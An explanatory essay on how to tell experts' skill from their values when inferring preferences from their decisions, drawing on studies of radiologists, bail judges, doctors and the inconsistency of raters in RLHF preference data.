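Regional comparisons always leave some doubt about whether the patients were alike. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, avoided most of this doubt by studying doctors who receive their patients almost at random. Chest X-rays ordered by emergency departments in US Veterans Affairs hospitals usually go to whichever radiologist is on call. The study covers 4.66 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. The researchers found that 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders strongly predicted who was diagnosed with pneumonia but barely predicted which radiologist a patient got.

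The radiologists still differed in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Economists had usually explained such gaps by differences in preferences. On that view, radiologists who diagnose more often are more afraid of missing a case, so they accept more false alarms.

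The researchers could test this explanation because untreated pneumonia gets worse. They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, each extra diagnosis would either catch a case or raise a false alarm, so more diagnoses could never go with more misses. In fact, the miss rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points for every extra point in the diagnosis rate, as Autor (2026) reports in *Roy Models Part 2*, a lecture on the published study. The rise was slightly larger, at 0.34, in the hospitals where assignment looked most random.

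Chan and colleagues conclude that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often are, on average, less accurate. They are unsure about more patients, and since missing pneumonia is worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics, they diagnose it when in doubt. Gentzkow says in *Missed diagnoses*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that some doctors diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure".

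To separate skill from values, the researchers fitted a model with two unknowns for each radiologist. The first is diagnostic skill, defined as the correlation between the radiologist's impression of an X-ray and the patient's true condition. It averages 0.85, and runs from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The second is how many times worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm. This ratio averages 6.71 and runs from 5.60 to 7.91. Each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate together determine both unknowns.

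The researchers then simulated a world in which all radiologists had the same skill, and another in which all had the same ratio:

| Difference removed | Fall in variation of diagnosis rates | Fall in variation of miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Ratio of miss to false alarm | 29% | No significant change |

The radiologists do want somewhat different things, and a learner that ignored this would also be wrong. But differences in skill have a larger effect on their decisions, and a much larger effect on their patients' outcomes.

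Smaller studies of other specialties fit this picture. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* tested six examiners on tumours of a salivary gland. The two who were worst at telling malignant tumours from benign ones were also the most inclined to call a tumour malignant. Six people are too few to establish a general rule.

Skill can also change which patients get treated without changing how many. In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2016) studied doctors who deliver babies and distinguished skill in deciding from skill in operating. Doctors who decide better perform fewer caesarean sections on low-risk mothers and more on high-risk ones, while those who operate better perform more at every risk level. A doctor with a high caesarean rate may therefore be responding sensibly to their own good results, but a learner that assumed the operation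 was equally safe whoever performed it would infer a preference for surgery.

### Two radiologists with the same values

The model of Chan and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how far differences in skill can mislead a learner. Each patient has a severity that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the patient has pneumonia if the severity exceeds some level v. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia, which puts v at 1.645. The radiologist sees a signal on the same scale, and the radiologist's skill, α, is the correlation between that signal and the severity.

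Let k be the ratio of a miss to a false alarm. As in the sepsis example, the radiologist should make the diagnosis when the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1/(1 + k). For a k of 6.71 this cost threshold is 13%. Given the signal, the severity is centred on α times the signal with a standard deviation of √(1 − α²), so the probability passes the threshold when the signal exceeds

cutoff = (v − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(k/(1 + k))) / α

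Here Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve below which a given share of people fall. For k = 6.71 it is 1.128.

Take two radiologists who both have a ratio of 6.71, one with a skill of 0.93 and the other with 0.76. The cutoff for the more accurate one is

(1.645 − 0.368 × 1.128) / 0.93 = 1.32

and 9.3% of signals are higher than that. For the less accurate one it is

(1.645 − 0.650 × 1.128) / 0.76 = 1.20

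and 11.5% are higher. Their results differ as follows:

| Skill | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.76 | 11.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The less accurate radiologist diagnoses more patients and misses nearly three times as many cases, even though both radiologists have the same values and each follows the best policy available to them.

Now suppose that a learner sees only the diagnosis rates and assumes that both radiologists have a skill of 0.93. It gets the more accurate one right. To explain the other's cutoff of 1.20, it has to solve the formula for k:

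Φ⁻¹(k/(1 + k)) = (1.645 − 0.93 × 1.20) / 0.368 = 1.44

This makes k/(1 + k) equal to 0.925, so k is about 12. The learner infers that this radiologist considers a miss about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, nearly double the true figure.

If the learner assumes the average skill of 0.85 for both, it infers a ratio of 5.2 for the more accurate radiologist and 7.5 for the less accurate one, overestimating one and underestimating the other. The gap between these estimates is as wide as the 10th-to-90th percentile range that Chan and colleagues estimated for real differences in values.

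The practical harm depends on the machine's skill. Suppose it reads X-rays with a skill of 0.93 and adopts the ratio of 12. It will diagnose 11.5% of patients instead of 9.3%. Among 1,000 patients, this prevents about two misses and adds 20 false alarms. By the radiologist's real values, two misses are as bad as about 15 false alarms, so the extra caution raises the total harm from the machine's errors by about 6%.

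### When the direction reverses

Less skilled experts can look either more or less cautious than skilled ones, so a learner cannot correct for skill with a simple rule. Chan and colleagues explain that greater skill has two opposing effects on a radiologist's decisions. It makes the radiologist trust a worrying signal more, which favours diagnosis, but it also leaves less doubt about patients whose signals look fairly normal, which favours sending them home. Either effect can be larger.

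In the next table, the ratio is 6.71 for everyone, but the skill and the share of patients with pneumonia vary. The inferred ratios come from a learner that assumes a skill of 0.93 in every row.

| True skill | Diagnosed, if 5% are ill | Inferred ratio | Diagnosed, if 1% are ill | Inferred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.3% | 2.7 | 0.06% | 0.03 |
| 0.76 | 11.5% | 12.3 | 1.8% | 5.5 |
| 0.93 | 9.3% | 6.7 | 2.0% | 6.7 |
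| 1.00 | 5.0% | 1.7 | 1.0% | 2.0 |

When 1% of patients are ill, the pattern reverses. The radiologist with a skill of 0.76 diagnoses fewer patients than the one with 0.93, and so seems less worried about misses, because a vague signal seldom raises the probability of illness from 1% to the threshold of 13%. A radiologist with a skill of 0.40, far below the usual range, almost never diagnoses pneumonia and appears not to care about it at all.

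A radiologist with a perfect skill of 1.00 also looks careless to the learner. No case is doubtful, so caution has no effect on the decisions. If the learner's model predicts some false alarms and there are none, the learner infers that the radiologist hardly minds missing a case. But these decisions give no information about the ratio, since any positive value would produce them.

### A learner that knows too much

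Hospital records often show how a case turned out, so a designer could give the learner each patient's true condition. Doing this to avoid these problems can make matters worse if the learner assumes that the radiologist also knew the condition.

Under the noisy-rational model, the log-odds of a diagnosis would then be βk for patients with pneumonia and −β for the rest. The less accurate radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 70% of the patients who have it (log-odds of 0.83) and 8.5% of those who don't (−2.38). So β is 2.38, and k is 0.83/2.38, or 0.35. The learner infers that this radiologist considers a miss about a third as bad as a false alarm. For the more accurate radiologist, the same calculation gives a k of 0.73.

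Here the learner fitted a separate rationality parameter to each radiologist, but this fails to capture differences in skill. The noisy-rational model assumes that experts see how good each option is and then choose with some randomness. These radiologists choose without randomness. Their errors come from what they could not see in the X-ray, and they deliberately lean towards diagnosis because they know they might be wrong.

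A learner can thus infer a ratio of 12 or of 0.35 for the same radiologist, whose true ratio is 6.71, depending on what it assumes about the radiologist's knowledge. The error in the signal is random in both cases and would average out of an estimate of a patient's severity, but not out of the inferred values, because misses and false alarms have different costs.

Autor's lecture also describes work with Caplin, Martin and Marx on training neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays. Engineers often train such networks to treat a miss as a worse error than a false alarm. The networks performed better when the researchers trained them without this weighting and applied it afterwards to the probabilities the networks produced. Weighting the errors during training had changed how well the networks learned to read the X-rays, as well as how readily they flagged pneumonia. So a designer who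 has inferred how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still has to keep that weighting separate from how the machine learns to diagnose.

### What the figure of 6.71 assumes

To correct for skill, Chan and colleagues needed nearly random assignment, millions of cases, and a disease that becomes apparent within days if a doctor misses it. Even then, they could not observe false alarms directly, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may or may not have had pneumonia. They inferred false alarms from an estimate that 5.1% of patients who might have had pneumonia did have it, and that estimate depends on the bell-curve model.

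The correction also replaces one assumption of rationality with another. The model allows radiologists to see poorly, but it assumes that they know exactly how poorly and choose the best cutoff for their skill. If the radiologist with a skill of 0.76 overconfidently believes it to be 0.93, this radiologist will use the cutoff of 1.32 and diagnose 9.3% of patients. A learner given the true skill will then infer a ratio of about 5.2 instead of 6.71, mistaking overconfidence for less concern about misses. Chan and colleagues consider this possibility in a version of the model in which radiologists share one ratio but misjudge their own skill. Some of the spread between 5.60 and 7.91 may therefore also come from error.

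An error common to all the radiologists would be even harder to detect. If fear of blame led all of them to diagnose more readily than they thought best for their patients, that fear would affect the average ratio, and comparing radiologists with one another would not reveal it. Random assignment makes the patients comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shared custom from the estimate, and neither does averaging over doctors in one region.

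## Telling an expert's mistakes from an expert's values

Chan and colleagues could separate radiologists' skill from their values only by assuming that each radiologist uses the best cutoff for that skill. Every method of inferring values needs some such assumption, because choices alone are compatible with any values. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), and argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the need for an assumption.

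### Three explanations of one doctor

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person decides, including biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. The learner has to infer both R and p from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the best case, in which the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

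Take a doctor who treats patients whenever the risk of sepsis is above 10%. At least three combinations produce exactly this behaviour:

| Kind of doctor | Reward | Planner | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Copy the doctor, mistakes included |
| Reversed values, always errs | −1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Anything except what the doctor does |
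| No values | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | Anything at all |

Any reward function fits the doctor's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine then does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

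Watching the doctor in more situations doesn't help, because the learner already knows what the doctor would do in all of them. Asking the doctor doesn't help either, because an answer is just more behaviour, and a doctor who always errs would also err when describing their own wishes.

The noisy-rational formula has the same problem, because changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it isn't inferred from the observed choices.

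Reversed values can look plausible. An appendix to the 2017 preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants the money, she must think he probably doesn't have the tens, but she must think he does if she wants to flatter him by letting him win. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, and nobody can tell which one Alice has without knowing what she believes about Bob's cards.

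### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the doctor can get the doctor's behaviour from it by running the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
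2. Each pair in the table consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 for whatever the doctor does".
3. The pairs in the table are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair takes little more than two minus signs. The doctor's true values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
5. A sensible account of the doctor, which agrees with human judgement about which actions were mistakes, is probably longer than the pairs in the table, because it has to specify the size of every bias.

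They prove the first four steps for programming languages that meet a condition discussed below, but argue only informally for the last. They point out that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a full account of anchoring would need many such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both across and within cultures, and even one person's view can change over time.

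This last step is the easiest for a critic to reject. The brain may contain something like a planner and a reward, and if so, the shortest program for the behaviour might also be the sensible account. But the sensible account would then only tie with the pairs in the table, since no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than they are.

A critic can also object to how Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity. The length of a program depends on the language, and in a contrived language a single character could stand for the true pair. They accept this and assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra lines really are few, but there is no agreed definition of one. Even a few lines might matter. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, reversed values are about a thousand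 times less likely than the true ones.

That is a fair reason not to worry much about reversed values, but it depends entirely on the choice of language, and no evidence can strengthen it. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used to make the predictions. It does matter for preferences, because two machines that maximise opposite rewards will do opposite things, however well both rewards predict the doctor's behaviour.

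Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. The preprint's appendix shows that the problem remains if the measure also counts running time, at least when the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but probably not other pairs that divide the work differently.

In practice, researchers reject a different premise, that the learner assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are likelier. Mindermann and Armstrong also recommend adding assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call "normative assumptions". People infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even methods that learn a person's biases from many tasks start from one, for example that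 people are close to noisily rational. Researchers have to find assumptions that are weak enough to believe but strong enough to be useful.

### Could any values explain this judge?

Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at liberty. They base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). A judge who detains people with a low recorded risk may be misjudging the risk. But the judge may also consider missed hearings very serious, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down.

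Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any values in a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs and any amount of private information, could have produced a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

The class covers judges who want to avoid two errors, releasing someone who then misses court and detaining someone who would have appeared. The first error may be any number of times as bad as the second, and this ratio, k, may vary with a short list of characteristics such as race and age. Such a judge detains a defendant when the risk of missing court seems higher than 1/(1 + k). Among defendants of the same race and age, the judge must therefore have placed everyone released below this threshold and everyone detained above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, no category of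 these released defendants should miss court more often than any category of the detained defendants would have. Rambachan calls a violation of this rule a misranking. A judge's private information cannot explain a misranking, because accurate estimates that used it would still put the released below the threshold and the detained above it.

The test requires two further assumptions. One is an exclusion restriction: some recorded characteristics, such as past missed hearings, affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how bad each error would be. Without this restriction, every category of defendant could have its own threshold, and some set of values would explain almost any pattern of decisions. Researchers can't infer the restriction from the decisions themselves, so Rambachan suggests taking it from earlier research or from legal and social norms about what judges should consider,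 or trying several versions to see whether the result changes.

The other assumption concerns missing outcomes. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court, and if the test allows for the possibility that all of them would have missed it, the judge can never fail. Near-random assignment of cases to judges limits the possibilities. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of the defendants in one category, and 9% of the category are released and then miss court. The 10% in jail might all have appeared or all have missed court, so if everyone in the category were released, between 9% and 19% would miss court. This range also applies to a stricter judge who receives similar defendants. If the stricter judge releases 70 out of every 100, and 7 of those miss court, then at most 12 (19 minus 7) of the 30 in jail, or 40%, would have missed court.

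Suppose the same judge also releases people in a riskier category, and 45% of them miss court. These releases imply a threshold of at least 45%, so the judge considers a missed hearing at most 1.2 times as bad as a needless detention. But the detentions imply a threshold of at most 40%, which puts the ratio at 1.5 or more, so no single ratio is consistent with both the releases and the detentions.

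### What the test found

Rambachan's 2022 working paper applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. There were so many kinds of defendant in the records that each kind had only about four cases on average, so Rambachan sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a program trained on the defendants whom other judges had released.

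| Characteristics that may affect the judge's values | Judges who failed | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction allows for some of the 25 judges failing by chance. The main result, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes, means at least five of the 25 busiest judges.

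The judges who failed underreacted to risk, acting as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less than they did. Every judge's largest misranking involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. A value learner could use this to decide which decisions to trust. Rambachan estimated that replacing these judges with an algorithm only in the extreme bands would do at least as well as the judges however one weighed the two errors, and up to 20% better by a cautious measure of social welfare. Replacing them in every case would do worse than the judges for some weightings. The judges may have had useful private information about the defendants in the middle bands.

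A judge can fail the test without misjudging any defendant's risk. For example, a judge who thinks detention is worse for people with no criminal record would require a higher risk before detaining them, which the exclusion restriction rules out. Judges might also care about crime, not only missed hearings, but Rambachan found similar results after counting re-arrests as failures.

A judge can also pass the test and still be wrong, because the test detects only inconsistent decisions. The doctor who halves every estimate of sepsis risk still ranks patients correctly, and so would pass. Rambachan's measure of underreaction has the same limitation. Suppose two defendants have true risks of 80% and 20%. One judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%, and another believes they are 75% and 43%. Both judges get the same score, because both act as if the odds differ by a factor of 4 when they really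 differ by a factor of 16. The measure shows that both judges understate differences in risk, but not whether either overestimates risk in general.

### Learning the threshold from hard cases

With stronger assumptions, a learner can estimate the threshold itself. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study an expert who makes yes-or-no decisions and minimises expected loss. They use the term "inverse decision theory" for the task of inferring the loss from the decisions. A false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c, so the expert acts when the probability is at least c, which is the same threshold as 1/(1 + k).

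Obvious cases provide no information about an expert's threshold, c. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease is negative, however much they fear an epidemic. If every probability is either 0 or 1, experts with thresholds of 1% and 99% make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that more data from such cases cannot help. For any method of estimating c from them, there is a true threshold for which the estimate is off by nearly 25 percentage points at least half the time. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model will still produce an estimate, but only because the model's formula links how often experts slip to how serious the slip is.

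Close calls are much more informative. Suppose the learner knows each patient's probability and looks for the point at which the doctor switches from waiting to treating. To find it within a margin of ε, the learner needs at least one patient whose probability is less than ε above the threshold and one whose probability is less than ε below it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a share p_c ε of patients falls within the margin on each side. The chance that m patients include none on a given side is at most exp(−p_c ε m). Allowing for both sides, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

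m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

For 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. If p_c is 1, the learner needs 185 decisions to find the threshold to within 2 percentage points. If close calls are a tenth as common, it needs 1,845. No method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor. For a doctor whose threshold is 10%, estimates within this margin imply that the doctor considers a missed case between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

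Halving the margin of error takes only twice as many decisions, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. This is because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the expert never makes random errors. One careless decision by a real doctor could lead the learner to infer the wrong threshold, or leave no threshold that fits all the decisions. Laidlaw and Russell criticise the noisy-rational model because it cannot represent systematic error, but their own model leaves out random error. They also assume that the learner knows how likely each outcome is given what the expert saw, which they admit is rarely true.

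They suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to find out whether a doctor treats them unequally. But as with the triage notes, a difference in c may come from misjudged risks rather than different values.

### Experts who ignore information

Laidlaw and Russell also show that a learner can recover the exact threshold of some experts who err systematically. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 10% uses only symptoms to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack, and ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose also that three quarters of the patients in each group have a clear ECG.

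| Risk from symptoms alone | ECG | Risk from symptoms and ECG | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Clear | 4% | Treat |
| 12% | Abnormal | 36% | Treat |
| 8% | Clear | 2% | Wait |
| 8% | Abnormal | 26% | Wait |

If a learner includes the ECG when it calculates risk, it finds that the doctor treats patients with a 4% risk and sends home patients with a 26% risk. No treatment threshold fits these decisions, so the doctor looks erratic. If the learner's model includes the fact that the doctor ignores the ECG, it can calculate risk from symptoms alone and correctly infer that the threshold is between 8% and 12%. It needs no more decisions than it would for a perfect doctor, provided that cases near the threshold are equally common when risk is calculated this way.

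This works if the expert's best available rules are monotone, meaning that raising the threshold may change some decisions from "treat" to "wait" but never the reverse. Rules based on a fixed subset of the information always meet this condition.

If the learner does not know what the doctor ignores, it has to consider many possibilities, and the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. It also needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, if a wrong guess about what the doctor ignores almost reproduces the doctor's decisions, it must also almost reproduce the decisions of doctors with slightly different thresholds. This excludes wrong guesses that fit only by coincidence. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which the condition fails and no amount of data reveals the threshold. If the doctor relies on just a few items in a long medical record, the number of decisions needed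 grows only with the logarithm of the record's length.

In all of these cases, the expert must make the best use of the information they consider. The doctor who halves every risk does not, so the learner would still get that doctor's threshold wrong. The learner also cannot identify c, even with unlimited data, if it has only the information that the expert's average loss is close to the minimum. It needs some information about how the expert errs.

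### Experts who knew more than the record shows

A learner can also see mistakes where there are none. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example in which doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a learner using standard methods may conclude that B is better for everyone and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

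Benac and colleagues measure how much information a record might be missing, on the assumption that the doctors chose well. They first fit one reward to the whole dataset. Then they hold it fixed as a baseline and, for each patient's stay, look for the smallest adjustments to it that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that more is missing. In simulations where the expert followed a hidden instruction to go left or right, the average adjustment was 1.2. When the expert faced two turns, it was 1.1 if one hidden instruction governed both and 2.7 if each turn had its own, so the measure tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions.

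The method was also tested on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors decided whether to give fluid and whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure.

| Information given to the learner | Actions matched by one reward | Actions matched after adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
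| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding weak predictors hardly changed the adjustment, but adding all the measurements reduced it by more than half. This supports using the size of the adjustment to measure how much information is missing. It also suggests that a learner with little recorded information will greatly overestimate how often doctors err.

But the match of about 90% does not show that the doctors were right. The program fits the adjustments to the same actions that the adjustments are then used to explain, and it reaches 90% even when given no information about the patient except the time. A doctor's habit of choosing one drug would also produce an adjustment. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data more. Rambachan's test is harder to satisfy. It allows judges to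 have any private information, but requires their results to be consistent with having used it well.

### Experts who had fewer options than the learner thinks

An expert may also have chosen well from a poor set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

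Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across a grid and gave the learner an incorrect list of the routes those people could choose from. They defined loss as how much worse this learner did than one that inferred the reward from the correct list. A negative loss means the incorrect list happened to help.

| Did the person have the best option? | Learner's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
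| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, others wrongly included | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing, others wrongly included | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most incorrect lists did no harm. The losses in the first two rows cancel because the person picks the same route from either list. Swapping the true list and the assumed one therefore turns any loss into an equal gain.

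The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose a clinic stocks only two old drugs, and the doctor prescribes the one with fewer side effects. If the learner's list omits the other old drug but includes several gentler new drugs that the clinic doesn't stock, the doctor appears to have picked the harshest option. The learner then infers that the doctor wants side effects, when the doctor was trying to avoid them.

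Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a list that includes everything the person could have done avoids this worst case. That is sensible when the real options are unknown, but the extra options can still cause errors. If the list includes scans, for example, a hospital without a scanner would seem to dislike them. They also drew most of their lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the one test based on a plausible human bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the machine's loss was 0.67.

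### Data that separate values from errors

Four kinds of data can replace some of these assumptions with evidence:

- Outcomes show which judgements were wrong. They make it possible to detect misrankings, and to check whether an expert's private information helped. They are often missing for one of the options, as with detained defendants, and they do not show which kind of error the expert considers worse.
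- Random assignment of cases makes different experts' cases comparable, so that differences in their decisions must come from the experts or their circumstances. It also limits what the missing outcomes could have been, because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain. It does not expose a bias that all the experts share.
- A record of what the expert knew should include the information they saw, the options they had and, ideally, their own estimate of the risk. If a doctor writes down 6% for patients of whom 12% turn out to have sepsis, the learner can correct for the halving and recover the true threshold of 10%.
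- Repeated judgements of the same case separate random error from missing information. Suppose that doctors choose treatment B 75% of the time for patients whose records look identical. If this is random error, two independent judgements of the same patient will disagree 37.5% of the time. If the doctors are responding to unrecorded blood pressure, the two judgements will always agree. A systematic error will also repeat itself, so agreement is not proof that the doctors are right, and the second judgement is useful only if the doctor doesn't remember the first.

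## Errors in the ratings used to train language models

Unlike hospital records, the comparisons used in RLHF show exactly which options the rater had. But often only one person judges each pair, and only once, and no later event shows whether the rater was right, as one can when a doctor misses pneumonia. A single choice could come from a firm preference, a random slip or a bias that every rater shares.

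### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small repeat test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Implied chance of picking the favourite |
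|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column assumes that a rater picks their favourite with probability p each time, independently. Two judgements then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. The implied log-odds are higher for strong preferences (1.70) than for slight ones (0.88), as the noisy-rational model predicts.

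This evidence is weak, though, because the gap between the two groups is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could have produced it. Participants could also answer "about the same", which would count as a change, so some of the 32% may not have been reversals.

Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where one answer was rated "much better". This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls, where a bias is most likely to decide the choice.

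In other repeat tests, consistency varied with the task. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers. On hidden repeats, one kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. One changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random error. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when people rated how similar two answers were, even after a long delay and with the order reversed. But similarity may be easier to judge than quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves and gave cyclic preferences when they compared complex, high-quality answers.

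### Ratings without a settled preference

Some raters may have no preference to report. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF data contain many of them, along with preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

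In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated on a 100-point scale, some people rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, and in 44 of these cases the exchanges were identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

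Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The cases include only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so this does not mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification depends on judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

A non-attitude does little harm if the rater answers at random, because the log-odds are then zero and the learner correctly infers that the rater prefers neither answer. The danger is that something irrelevant determines the choice instead, since even a slight influence is enough when the rater has hardly any preference.

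The wording of a request can cause errors in its ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

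Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of raters judged content to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But the scale could explain part of the pattern, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

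They concede that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one reflect stable preferences, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They object to treating that person the same way as someone whose choice depends on the wording. Repeat tests cannot catch every problem with ratings. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still give the same answers every time.

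### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice a false record of their own choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why. On four of those pages, Wu instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

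The experiment measures how poorly people catch a wrong record of their choices. It does not show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary, or measure how often they were wrong. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked. In 42 they gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to tell. The explanation page showed only one answer, so participants could not compare it with the other, and nobody swaps choices like this in ordinary rating work. The result does suggest that asking raters to confirm or explain their choices is a weak check.

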